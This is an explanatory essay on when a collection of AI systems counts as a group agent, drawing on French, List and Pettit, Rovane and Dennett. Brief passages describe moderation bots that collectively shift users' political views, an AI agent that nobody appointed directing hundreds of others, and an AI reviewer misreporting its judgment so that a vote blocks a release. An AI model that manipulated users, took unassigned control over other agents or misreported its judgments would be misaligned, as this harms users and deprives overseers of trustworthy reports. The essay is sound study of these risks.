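# When a collection of AI systems counts as a group agent

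## What is the difference between a group agent and an aggregate?

A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, with something like beliefs and goals of its own and actions that belong to it as a whole. Companies, courts and states are the usual examples. An aggregate consists of several agents or systems whose joint effects are not the actions of any further agent. Crowds and markets are usually considered aggregates. Philosophers and sociologists have disputed the boundary for more than a century. AI safety researchers have recently taken up the dispute because developers now run large numbers of AI systems that respond to one another.

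Sentences about groups can have a distributive or a corporate reading. "The people in the park ran for shelter" is distributive, because it is true if each person ran, and a complete list of what each person did leaves nothing out. "The company sued its supplier" is corporate, because it ascribes one act to one body. No employee sued anybody, the lawyer who filed the papers did so on the company's behalf, and most of the staff may never have heard of the case. Some sentences allow both readings. "The committee opposes the budget" may mean that every member dislikes it, or that the committee passed a motion against it, perhaps with several members privately in favour. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out, people use the corporate reading freely, for example when they say that one country wants something that conflicts with the interests of another.

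We can't tell which groups are agents from grammar alone. The philosopher Peter French argued that predicates such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment" can be true only of collectives. He saw this as a problem for methodological individualism, the view that social phenomena should be explained by individuals' attitudes, actions and relations. But a crowd can surround an embassy, which no individual in it can do, as long as enough people stand in the right places. So a predicate can be true only of a group without showing that the group intended anything.

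### French's aggregates and organized collectivities

French gave the distinction its best-known form in his book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He described an aggregate collectivity as a mere collection of people, such as one's neighbours, a teenage gang or a mob, whose identity changes with any change in its membership. Saying that a mob lynched a man therefore means that those particular people did. He called organizations such as clubs, universities, corporations and armies "conglomerate" collectivities. They can continue to exist as their members change, and what is true of the organization need not be true of anyone in it.

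Galton (2010) uses a choir to show how a group differs from the set of its members. At any time when the choir exists, there is a set containing exactly the people who are its members then. The choir is not identical with any of these sets, because it gains and loses singers while a set's membership never changes.

French then added three features that he found in every organized collectivity and in no aggregate: an internal organization with decision procedures, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those that apply outside the group, and defined roles that give some members power over others. The decision procedures matter most for agency. When eight directors raise their hands in a meeting, the company's rules make it correct to redescribe this as the company deciding to sue. French called the internal decision structure a licence for such redescriptions, and he held that the resulting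 intention may be one that nobody on the staff has.

Pfeiffer raises two objections in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (1990). The first concerns one of French's own aggregates, the neighbours who, as the story then went, looked on while a man murdered Kitty Genovese. A woman on the second floor might have glanced at a man on the third and taken her cue from his calm. Residents might have feared one neighbour's sharp tongue, or deferred to another. These would be rudimentary versions of all three features, so Pfeiffer concludes that neighbours and corporations differ in degree. The example is weaker than he supposes, because a glance that influences someone is not yet a procedure whose result counts as the group's decision, and his story includes no such procedure.

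His other objection is more damaging. Retired employees of Gulf Oil, shown what the firm has become after ten years of new staff, may insist that it is no longer the same company. French can answer that the policies and procedures have stayed the same, but then his test is no longer membership but procedures. Surviving turnover is also not enough to make a group an agent. A queue outside a bakery can last all morning while every person in it changes, and nobody thinks the queue is an agent. French's distinction can therefore separate agents from non-agents only if it rests on the decision structure.

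### Correlated behaviour, joint action and group agency

People can behave alike without acting together, and even acting together doesn't always create a further agent. A 1990 example from the philosopher John Searle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, illustrates the first point. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each runs to the same central shelter. They may take care not to collide, but they converge only because each wants to get out of the rain. Their behaviour is correlated, but they aren't acting together. If the same people made the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance, they would be acting together, even though the two scenes would look the same.

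Searle located the difference in intention. Each dancer runs as part of what "we" are doing, and Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, a later printing of the 1990 essay, holds that such collective intentions cannot be analysed into a sum of individual ones. Many philosophers who reject his view that collective intentions are primitive still accept that they are more than a sum of individual intentions. Adding mutual knowledge to the sum is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of two travellers who each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know of each other's plans, but do not thereby intend to go together.

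Michael Bratman has developed the leading account of shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. It requires that each person intends that they do the thing together, that each intends this to come about through both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and that all this is common knowledge between them. If two people both intend that they paint the house, but one means to paint it green all over and the other purple, they do not yet share an intention. If they also have no disposition to resolve the clash, they are not cooperating either. When Bratman's conditions hold, there is joint action, which means several agents doing something together, whether or not they form a group agent.

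The two painters do not create a third agent. Searle refused to posit a new mind every time people cooperate, and Bratman's account needs no group subject beyond the participants. Group agency, if it exists, can also occur without the shared commitment that joint action involves. The encyclopedia's example is a physics student in the United States during the space race. Her grant exists to help the country beat the Soviet Union, and her research serves that aim, but she cares only about her career and her mortgage. If the United States is an agent, she is part of it and helps it act without sharing its goal.

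So a defender of group agents has to show that the collective has something beyond joint action. Philip Pettit, one of the chief defenders, looks for a collective whose conduct makes sense given its own representations and goals, and which revises those representations as its evidence changes. Joint action is easy to mistake for group agency in AI, where observers who find that several systems have cooperated may immediately speak of what "the system" wanted.

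### AI agents and five ways of combining them

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model running in a loop with tools and memory. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, such as web search or running code. When the model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches some limit. For longer work the agent needs memory, usually notes or files that it writes and later reads back. A language model set up this way can plan over several steps and act on a user's behalf, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

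"Agent" is an industry term here, and calling a single AI system an agent does not settle whether it has beliefs or goals in the philosophical sense. The survey denies that models have intrinsic agency. But a group can be an agent without every member being one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defends the view that a system may have a high degree of agency through the interactions of much simpler parts.

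Developers combine models and agents in many ways, of which five will do for comparison. Suppose that a firm wants a long contract checked.

A firm could use an ensemble to review a contract. Several models read the contract and separately answer the same question, such as whether the firm can safely sign. A rule like majority vote combines their answers.

A pipeline is a sequence of components, each working on the previous one's output, in an order the developer fixed in advance. When a firm uses one to review a contract, the first component extracts the clauses, the next compares them with the firm's standard terms, and the last drafts a memorandum.

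An orchestrator is an AI agent that makes such choices as it goes. It reads the contract, divides the task, and starts subagents for the parts, perhaps one for tax and another for liability. It then combines their reports and may ask a subagent to do more work.

A swarm has no central controller. Many agents read from and write to a shared message store, such as a board or a folder of files, and each chooses its next step based on what it finds there. For example, one agent posts that clause 14 looks odd, and others read the post and either investigate or ignore it.

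The firm might also offer the job on a market of trading agents, each with its own budget and client. The agents bid for the work, subcontract parts of it to one another, and respond to prices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers what may follow once AI systems match the full range of human abilities, describes how auctions and price signals could coordinate vast numbers of agents this way.

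### Why the question arises for AI

The same work suggests that future AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose goals might differ from those of their members. Others worry that this could happen without anyone planning it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses this worry most fully, and lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that make populations of AI agents risky. It defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that a complex whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. It distinguishes this from mere accumulation and divides it into emergent capabilities and emergent goals.

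Termite colonies illustrate both emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, but the colony builds one proficiently, so mound-building is an emergent capability. The goal of building a mound is also emergent, because it would be unreasonable to ascribe it to a single termite, but ascribing it to the colony may predict the colony's behavior very well. A collective can have one without the other, since its capabilities don't determine its goals.

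Their AI examples differ in the same respect. One example joins three narrow systems in an automated cycle of testing and revision. The first system plans research, the second predicts the properties of molecules and the third synthesizes chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any of them alone. The combination need not have goals of its own, because the person who runs it may supply the purpose. The example for goals is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is assigned to raise engagement or filter out unwanted content, and together they systematically shift users' political views.

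The bots are hypothetical, and a steady political drift could be a side effect of many separate filters, much as pollution is a side effect of many separate drivers. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal wherever doing so helps with prediction. Ascribing one here would help most if the bots compensated when something blocked the drift, but the example leaves open whether they would. In experiments on conventions, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that populations of AI agents develop a bias towards particular conventions even when each agent is unbiased in isolation. It also reports that a committed minority, as small as about 2 per cent of the population with some models, can overturn an established convention. These are real group-level effects, but a population can settle on a convention without pursuing it as a goal.

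The distinction matters for safety. If a collective has new capabilities but no goals of its own, someone can ask who is using those capabilities and for what. But a collective with its own goals could be dangerous even if every member passed inspection.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that their discussion of collective agency in AI systems was quite speculative. They cited a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination, but they knew of no case among advanced AI agents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a possible case from the incidents of that year, in which an AI agent that nobody had appointed came to direct hundreds of others. The paper nonetheless treats the population as agents that responded differently, rather than as a single actor, because some declined to take part or challenged their peers.

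### What agency leaves open

Calling a collective an agent does not imply that it is conscious. Matthew Baddorf has argued that anything with a mind must have conscious experience, that collectives have none, and that they are therefore not fit to bear responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) records his argument and notes that others do not go that far. Someone can accept that companies feel nothing and still hold that they pursue goals. Baddorf's argument counts against this view only if having a goal requires consciousness, and those who define agency by what a system does reject that premise.

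Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A dog that steals a sausage is an agent, but few people would call it guilty. Axeman (1990) explains in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* that French distinguished metaphysical, moral and legal notions of a person but treated the first two as interdependent, so showing that a corporation acted intentionally was enough to make it a moral person. Christian List and Pettit distinguish agency from moral responsibility. They hold that a group agent is blameworthy only if the matter is grave, the group has full knowledge of its guilt, and it has control over what it does.

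Legal personhood is also different from group agency. It is a status that lets its holder own property, make contracts and go to court, and the law can confer it on things that do nothing by themselves. A shell company with no staff is a legal person, while a smuggling ring with leaders, plans and a division of labour may have no legal standing. Axeman concludes that every corporation is only a legal entity, and that all the intentions involved belong to human beings. Even if she is wrong, "the company sued" is poor evidence of group agency by itself, because the sentence is just as true when the company is one man with a mailing address.

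## What must a group have to function as an agent?

French's distinction ultimately rests on a company's decision structure, so that structure must supply something that a bakery queue lacks. List and Pettit try to identify it in their book *Group Agency* (2011), starting with agency in general rather than with groups or people. On their account, an agent has representational states, which play the role of beliefs and encode how things are, and motivational states, which play the role of desires or goals and encode how things are to be. It can also process these states and act on them, so that it intervenes where the world falls short of its goals.

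On this functional account, a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In a person, the state is presumably some pattern in the brain. In a company, it could be an entry in the stock records, provided that staff change the entry when goods leave the warehouse and order more when the number gets low. If nobody updates or consults the records, the same figures do not represent anything for the company.

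### The robot and the table

The book's simplest agent is a small robot, which Pettit describes again in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). Its only goal is for every bottle, cup and glass on a table top to stand upright. Receptors scan the objects, and when they register a bottle on its side, the robot drives over, grasps it and levers it up. It adjusts how far it drives and how wide it opens its grip based on the bottle's position and size.

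A single success is little evidence of agency, because a machine that had stored one sequence of movements could also set a bottle upright if somebody laid the same bottle in the same spot each time. It would fail if someone moved the bottle or swapped it for a wine glass. Pettit therefore requires an agent to pursue its goal across varied circumstances, adjusting what it does to what it registers. The circumstances must vary considerably, since a sunflower reliably turns to face the sun and hardly anyone wants to count it as an agent. Pettit doesn't specify how much variation is enough. He relies on intuition to rule out the sunflower, but intuition will be less help with the many systems between the plant and the robot.

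The robot may also fail without ceasing to be an agent. List and Pettit judge its performance by three standards of rationality:

- Attitudes should fit the facts. The robot breaches this standard if poor light makes it register a standing bottle as a fallen one.
- Attitudes should fit one another. It would breach this one by registering the same bottle as both standing and lying down.
- Actions should fit attitudes. If the robot registers a fallen bottle, has the goal of righting it and rolls away, its action does not fit.

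An agent has to meet these standards only for the most part, and in conditions that are normal for it, because any stricter requirement would disqualify humans too.

A group can act together successfully and still fail the test of varied circumstances. Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone, but everyone can see that a human chain would work, and each person joins it expecting the others to do the same. This joint action succeeds, but nothing about how the group is organized settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan helpful individuals like these would have come up with.

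A lifeguard service, by contrast, has a rota, a boat, and somebody whose job is to choose between the boat and the rope, so the question about the raft has an answer, though perhaps the one about the cliff does not. Pettit describes an organized group as having a higher-level plan for working out particular plans. This plan gives the group a settled way of updating its attitudes when circumstances change, and he expects this to hold when staff change too.

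### Why majority voting is not enough

A group whose members disagree needs a decision procedure, a rule or process that turns their inputs into one set of attitudes and actions for the group. Majority voting is the obvious choice, but it can fail even when every voter is reasonable.

Suppose a software firm has three AI reviewers decide whether to release an update. All three accept the firm's rule to release if and only if the tests pass and the licence for some borrowed code is clear. The test logs are messy and the licence is badly drafted, so the reviewers disagree.

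| | Tests pass | Licence is clear | Release (if and only if both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer's row is consistent. B opposes release because of the licence, and C opposes it because of the tests. The bottom row is inconsistent because the panel finds both conditions met and accepts the rule, but refuses to release. If one part of the firm acts on the first two verdicts and another acts on the third, one will ship the update and the other will hold it back, each following a majority.

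People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and they still count as agents. But a person who notices a contradiction is usually bothered by it and gives up one of the beliefs. Pettit thinks majority voting can leave a group with a contradiction and no way to respond to it. He calls the resulting choice the discursive dilemma. A group can let its attitudes follow its members' views on each question, or it can keep its attitudes rational, but it can't be sure of doing both.

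List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. For linked questions like those above, no method can always return a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of votes, gives each voter equal weight, and applies the same rule to every proposition and its negation, using only the votes on that proposition. The firm could prevent contradictions by requiring unanimity before the panel says either yes or no to anything, but here that would leave the panel with no view about the tests, the licence or the release. Making Reviewer A's word final would also give consistent answers, but the other two reviewers' votes would have no effect.

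The dilemma arises only where questions are connected. If the firm asks its reviewers only whether to release, the majority answers no, and that answer has nothing to contradict. An ensemble used this way may perform very well, and that may be enough for anyone who judges a procedure more by its results in its own setting than by the coherence of its outputs. But the panel can't then tell the programmers what to fix, because most of the reviewers would say the tests are fine and most would say the licence is fine.

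#### Voting on the premises

The firm could instead use premise-based voting, in which the reviewers vote only on the tests and the licence, and the firm applies its rule to the results. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the firm releases the update. The panel's views are now consistent, and it can reuse its finding about the licence when another update contains the same code.

The drawback is that the panel releases an update that two of its three members, B and C, think it should hold back. If the release goes badly, both can say they were against it.

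Premise-based voting can also give members a reason to misreport their judgments. Reviewer B believes that the tests pass but opposes release. If B votes no on the tests, that premise fails by two votes to one and the firm does not release the update, as B wanted. A reviewer that aims only to answer accurately would have no motive to do this, but one instructed to keep risky software from reaching customers might. The procedure also requires someone to decide beforehand which questions are the premises. The firm's rule settles that here, but in a dispute over whether a product is "safe enough", people may disagree mainly about which premises to use.

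#### Adding a feedback step

Pettit proposes a different remedy, the straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against what they have already accepted. If it fits, they adopt it for the time being. If it doesn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that clash and reject one or more of them.

In the example, the reviewers would accept that the tests pass and that the licence is clear. Their vote against release would then conflict with these findings, and they would have to reconsider. They could decide to release after all, or re-examine the logs or the licence. A separate committee might check for such conflicts and might also correct them. Or it could list the consistent combinations in advance and ask the reviewers to choose one. There are four: both conditions hold and the update goes out, or the update is held back because only the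 tests pass, only the licence is clear, or neither condition holds.

A feedback step takes time and needs a person or program to do the checking. It can also end in deadlock. Pettit grants that if no member will revise a vote, the group fails as a purported group and may have to dissolve.

A firm might avoid deadlock by always keeping the earlier verdicts and overriding the latest one, but then the order of questions decides the outcome. If the reviewers vote on the tests, the licence and the release in that order, the update goes out. If they vote on the release first, they reject it by two votes to one. Once they then accept that the tests pass, the rule forces them to declare that the licence is not clear, although two of the three have read it and think that it is.

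In this example, the majority's answers contradict one another, so any consistent outcome commits the panel to at least one answer that most of its members reject. Pettit concludes that a group that keeps itself rational has to form a mind of its own. The example shows that one cannot infer the panel's attitude on each question from its members' views on that question alone. It does not settle whether someone who knew all the votes and the procedure would have anything further to explain.

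### Charts, voices and commitments

In French's account, a company's internal decision structure has two parts. The first is an organizational chart, which sets out the firm's posts and levels and who answers to whom. The second is a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the firm's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a rule that a committee's decision takes effect once the board has ratified it. Others require decisions to accord with the firm's basic policies. French compared the chart to the grammar of corporate decisions and the recognition rules to their logic.

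French's structure explains why only some of an employee's acts count as the company's, a difference the functional account leaves out. If a purchasing manager orders steel within her limit and in line with policy, the company has bought steel. But if she uses the same form to order a boat for herself, the company has not decided to buy a boat. However, the structure doesn't restrict the content of the company's decisions. A board could follow its procedures and ratify all three majority verdicts on the software update, and each would then be the company's decision. So we can use the structure to identify which acts belong to a group, but the group may still lack a point of view that could guide them.

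In a 2023 paper, Pettit tries to cover both matters by listing five elements of group agency: flexible organization, members' acquiescence, an authorized spokesperson, a constructed voice and a capacity for commitment. The lifeguard service described earlier is an example of flexible organization, and the other four elements explain how human beings can achieve it.

#### Members who go along

Members of a group agent must play the parts it requires of them and accept that others will play theirs. Pettit holds that they must do this intentionally, but only in the weak sense that they foresee the effect of their actions, whether or not they aim at it. A climber who sets off up a dangerous mountain, foreseeing and regretting the risk, knowingly endangers her health even though that is not her purpose. Similarly, an employee can help sustain a company while caring only about her wage, as long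 as she foresees that her work will contribute to the company's performance. If she didn't foresee this, Pettit thinks we would hardly regard her as a member.

Acquiescence need not be voluntary. A worker whose only alternative is starvation has no acceptable choice, and if her employer is harsh she may also be unwilling, but she is still a member. Acquiescence is therefore a much weaker condition than the consent that social contract theories require, or the shared intention of two people painting a house together.

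#### A voice for the group to follow

Members can go along with a group's aims and beliefs only if they can find out what these are. Pettit takes the simplest solution from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher. A company of merchants might name one spokesperson, let that person set and update the company's aims and its view of its situation, and then assign tasks accordingly. The spokesperson could direct everything personally, or leave most of it to standing routines and step in when these fail.

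The spokesperson's words determine what the company thinks, rather than reporting a view it already holds, because the members have accepted that they will follow those words when acting in its name. Pettit admits that such a group may not be a further agent. One could equally well describe it as a single agent, the spokesperson, who has got other people to carry out his plans.

The example of the software reviewers shows why a majority vote can't be relied on to do the spokesperson's job, although Hobbes thought it could. Pettit's fourth element addresses this problem by requiring the members to construct a voice, using a procedure that draws on their individual views and corrects the result for consistency. They can't adopt a voice that already exists, as they would a dictator's.

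The authority of such a voice is less secure than Pettit's account at first suggests. A chief executive may announce that safety comes first while the company pays its managers according to how fast they ship. If everyone keeps doing what the bonuses reward, the announcement has not changed the company's priorities. Pettit can accept this, because he makes the voice's authority depend on the members' acquiescence. He also allows that a group has attitudes its voice never states. If a group has accepted one claim, and has also accepted that it implies a second, we may expect the group to infer the second, relying on a belief that all the members share but none has put into words. But a spokesperson can be wrong about unspoken attitudes like these.

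#### Promises without the usual excuses

The fifth element is the capacity to make commitments. A person who doesn't do what she said she intended to do may offer the excuse that she was mistaken about her own mind, or that she has since changed it. In Pettit's terms, she avows an attitude if she gives up the first excuse, and pledges it if she gives up both. A group whose voice determines its attitudes can't plausibly claim to have been mistaken about them, so whatever it says about them is at least an avowal. It can also pledge its intentions, as a company does when it signs a contract. The company has a reason to keep its word, since others will rely on it only if it has done so before.

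The argument about avowals works for attitudes that the voice has created, but less well for the company with the bonuses, which might truthfully plead that it had misjudged its own priorities. Pettit does not make commitment a strict requirement. He says the first four elements could be enough for a group agent to form, and the ability to commit itself would then follow. He thinks group agents probably need this ability to do their usual jobs, which involve dealing with customers, creditors and one another.

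### Rovane's alternative

Rovane (2014) agrees with List and Pettit that group agents are real, but she objects to what they say about individuals. They regard human beings as natural persons and hold that groups become agents through the way human beings combine. She finds these two views unstable together. Her objection concerns rational unity, a system's disposition to keep its beliefs, goals and actions consistent with one another. In her view, nobody has it simply by being born human. It always takes effort and will, and people can achieve it within a single life, across several lives, or within only part of one.

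Her example of unity across several lives is a philosophy department that has to set the requirements for its doctorate. The staff could argue and then vote. If a student then asked why the department requires a particular course, the only answer would be that the vote went that way. Or the staff could pool every consideration that any of them thinks relevant and work out what would be best given all of them. The department would then have reasons to give the student, and the full reasoning might not be that of any one professor. A commitment to working things out together in this way, for the sake of a project that requires it, is what makes an agent. The department's point of view includes only the considerations that bear on its project, so it excludes things like the professors' holidays and mortgages.

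Rovane accepts a strange consequence of this. When a professor thinks on the department's behalf, her thoughts belong to the department's point of view, and the rest of her life belongs to an agent somewhat smaller than a whole human being. Suppose she would privately like to abolish the logic requirement but drafts the department's case for keeping it. Pettit would describe her as one agent who goes along with a decision she dislikes. Rovane would say there are two points of view, each of which may be consistent. Pettit's description is closer to how people talk about their jobs, and it more easily explains how the professor can weigh loyalty to the department against her own opinion, or resign. Rovane can reply that this conflict arises only if the professor is also trying to achieve unity across her whole life, which many people do but don't have to.

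List and Pettit also differ from Rovane about what unity consists of. For List and Pettit, it is enough that a system is reliably disposed to correct itself. Rovane requires a commitment, which she thinks no account of dispositions can capture. People can fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, as long as they think they ought to live up to it and treat the failure as grounds for self-criticism.

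If the software firm installed a script that deleted the latest vote whenever it clashed with earlier ones, the panel's verdicts would stay consistent, as the functional account requires. Rovane would see no commitment in this unless the reviewers themselves thought they ought to resolve clashes. She can explain why a contradiction is a fault in the panel, and not just a result of how three reviewers happened to vote. But her condition is difficult to apply to machines. We can observe whether a system corrects itself, but an engineer can describe even its self-criticism as another disposition. Before using Rovane's test on a collective of AI systems, we would have to settle whether such systems can be committed to anything.

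### Which conditions presuppose human members?

List's 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* argues that group agents and AI systems raise similar moral and regulatory problems, because both may be non-human, goal-directed agents and both can affect the social world. The parallel is possible because the functional conditions for agency don't depend on what an agent is made of. Someone who accepts that a court can be an agent because it has representations and goals and acts on them can't reject a machine that does the same merely because it is a machine, or a collective merely because its members are machines. The parallel doesn't show that any particular machine or collective meets the conditions.

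Philosophers worked out the organizational conditions with clubs and companies in mind. Flexible organization does not require people, however, since the tidying robot has it without having any members. French's structure needs something to fill its posts and apply its rules, and software could in principle do both.

Acquiescence is the condition most likely to be specific to human beings, and Pettit's treatment of insects suggests that agency as such does not require it. He is willing to regard an ant colony or a beehive as an agent. The insects contribute more or less mechanically, much as cells do in a body, and together they keep the colony going through changes in its nest sites, food and enemies. He allows that a flock of birds might do something similar if each bird moves towards any food it detects and stays within a certain distance of its neighbours. He thinks human beings could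 not form a group agent this way, because we regard whatever we contribute as our own action, for which others can in principle hold us responsible. Acquiescence therefore explains how creatures like us form a group agent.

AI members do not fit neatly with either employees or bees. Suppose the firm sends one reviewer a licence and asks whether it is clear, without mentioning the panel, the tests or the update. Under the rule for employees, the reviewer is not a member, because it can't foresee that it is contributing to anything. If we treat it as Pettit treats a bee, its ignorance makes no difference. The second approach seems better, because the rule for employees depends on human ideas about responsibility, and telling the reviewer about the panel would not change whether the panel tracks the facts and acts on them. A defender of the stricter rule could answer that a language model, unlike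 a bee, can understand its place in a larger plan, and that this ability should count for something. It may well count when we ask who is to blame.

A literal spokesperson requires members who understand words, which bees don't. But a spokesperson's job is to settle one set of goals and representations and get the members to act on it. A shared file of instructions might do this for AI agents, if they in fact follow it. A group needs a constructed voice whenever its members hold separate views on connected questions, as the three reviewers do, whether or not the members are human. Making commitments requires language, and others who will hold the group to its word. A beehive can't make commitments, so anyone who considers this capacity essential to group agency would have to deny that insect colonies are agents.

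### A point of view without experience

Rovane distinguishes the point of view from which an agent deliberates from the one from which a human being is conscious of her thoughts and the bodily one from which she perceives and moves. People usually have all three. A philosophy department can have the deliberative kind without the other two, so it can have a point of view without having experiences. It needs beliefs and goals that bear on a common question and a way of applying them to that question. Its members have to talk or write to one another to do what a single person can do silently.

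In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that those who accept group agents should not also accept group consciousness. On his view, group agents lack phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. His argument draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system carries as an integrated whole, beyond what its parts carry separately. The staff of a company exchange some words and documents, but this is very little information compared with what constantly passes between the parts of a brain.

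Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialists, who think that consciousness is wholly physical, should probably accept that the United States is conscious. List uses integrated information theory to argue against him, but that theory is much disputed, and those who reject it will need another reason to deny that states and companies have experiences. List thinks the question of experience affects how we should treat such agents. In his 2021 paper, he suggests that conscious AI systems, if there ever were any, might have a claim to a stronger moral status than agency alone would give them.

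## Is it enough that treating a group as an agent predicts what it does?

We can't observe a company's beliefs directly, so anyone who applies List and Pettit's conditions has to start from what the company does. As Strohmaier (2019) notes in *Two theories of group agency*, List and Pettit hold that a system's performance should settle which beliefs and goals we ascribe to it, and that its make-up is at best indirect evidence of how it will perform. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance makes something an agent. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

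### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting a system, the design stance and the physical stance. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) illustrates both with a computer. From the design stance, we assume the machine will work as designed, so pressing the L key will put an L on the screen. From the physical stance, we rely on what we know about its materials and the laws of nature. If someone has spilled water on the keyboard, only the physical stance lets us predict that no L will appear.

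Neither the physical stance nor the design stance is much use to someone playing against a chess program, because tracing what its circuits will do would take far too long. A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the program knows the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will move as a rational opponent would. The prediction is rarely exact, but Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that it usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

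Dennett defends a position he calls mild realism, on which beliefs are more than a convenience for the person making the predictions. It lies between two opposed views that he describes in *True Believers*. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside a person. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. He explains mild realism with pictures made of dots.

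Each picture has 900 dots, arranged as black bars on a white background, with some random noise added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots depart from the bars, the sender can instead state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, so the list takes 90 bits, and the whole message is much shorter than 900 bits. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that stating the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if no one can come up with that description.

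Beliefs and desires describe a pattern in what people do, even though some actions don't fit it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's example of Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. They would still miss something objective if they didn't see him as someone who wants to buy shares, because he could have placed the same order with different movements.

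### Tollefsen's argument

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extends this approach to groups in *Organizations as true believers* (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), and in her book *Groups as Agents* (2015). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is an intentional agent if and only if we can reliably explain and predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational and ascribing to it the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its position ought to have.
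2. We interpret some organizations in this way, following the same rules as when we interpret individuals.
3. The resulting ascriptions explain what these organizations do and reveal patterns that we would otherwise miss.
4. If ascriptions have this explanatory power, the assumption of rationality behind them is justified.
5. Therefore, some organizations are intentional agents.

One of her examples is how the Ford Motor Company responds when petrol prices rise. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that fewer people will buy them while petrol is expensive, so we can expect it to cut their price. We can predict this without knowing anything about the particular managers who will decide.

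Most of the disagreement is over premise 1. In her review of the book, also titled *Groups as Agents*, Ritchie points out that Tollefsen assumes interpretivism without arguing for it. She also asks who the interpreter is. Two analysts may interpret Ford differently, and either may be wrong, but whether Ford believes it should cut its prices ought not to depend on who is interpreting it. Strohmaier therefore formulates the view using an idealized interpreter who knows everything about a system's behaviour and can process it all.

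A false theory can also make successful predictions. Sailors have navigated well by supposing that the stars turn around the earth. Tollefsen's encyclopedia entry on collective intentionality grants that false theories sometimes explain a good deal. It claims only that, unless something defeats it, explanatory power is evidence that our ascriptions to groups are not simply false. That claim is weaker than premise 1 and easier to defend.

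### Thermostats, lecterns and the human race

If successful prediction is enough, far too many things may count as agents. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which we can predict with complete success by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He answers that supposing this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match.

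A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does something. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett considers the description that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett replies with a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by various sights and smells, and a physiologist would probably find nothing common to these episodes that is absent from the rest of its behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food brings them together. Everything the thermostat does comes from one simple mechanism, so mentioning its desires adds nothing to a description of that mechanism.

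Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, one that takes into account how hard it is to interpret a system as having a pattern. With a long enough codebook, someone could match the jostling of molecules in a stone to the moves of a chess game, but all the information about the game would come from the codebook. Millhouse argues that when a system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation.

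The awkward cases among groups are the large, loosely connected ones. Strohmaier observes that we can roughly predict humanity's behaviour by ascribing to it the intention to raise the global temperature, though hardly anyone thinks humanity is an agent with that intention. He notes that humanity fails List and Pettit's standards of rationality, since people also close coal plants, which works against that intention. Tollefsen would add a requirement from the philosopher Donald Davidson that an agent produce language we can interpret, which would also exclude the beehives that Pettit accepts as agents.

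Bennett's condition gives a better reason for not counting humanity as a group agent. Warming is a by-product of people heating their homes and driving to work. If engineers found a way to do these things without emissions, nobody would look for another way to warm the planet. By contrast, a company that wants to enter a market will try a partnership when the regulator blocks a takeover, and its desire to enter the market explains both of these very different acts.

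### Are we only predicting the members?

An observer can predict a crane quite well by supposing that it wants to get a girder to the fourth floor, but it's the operator who wants this. Similarly, we may predict Ford by thinking, without noticing, about what car executives usually want. If so, premise 2 is false, and we are interpreting a number of people rather than the company.

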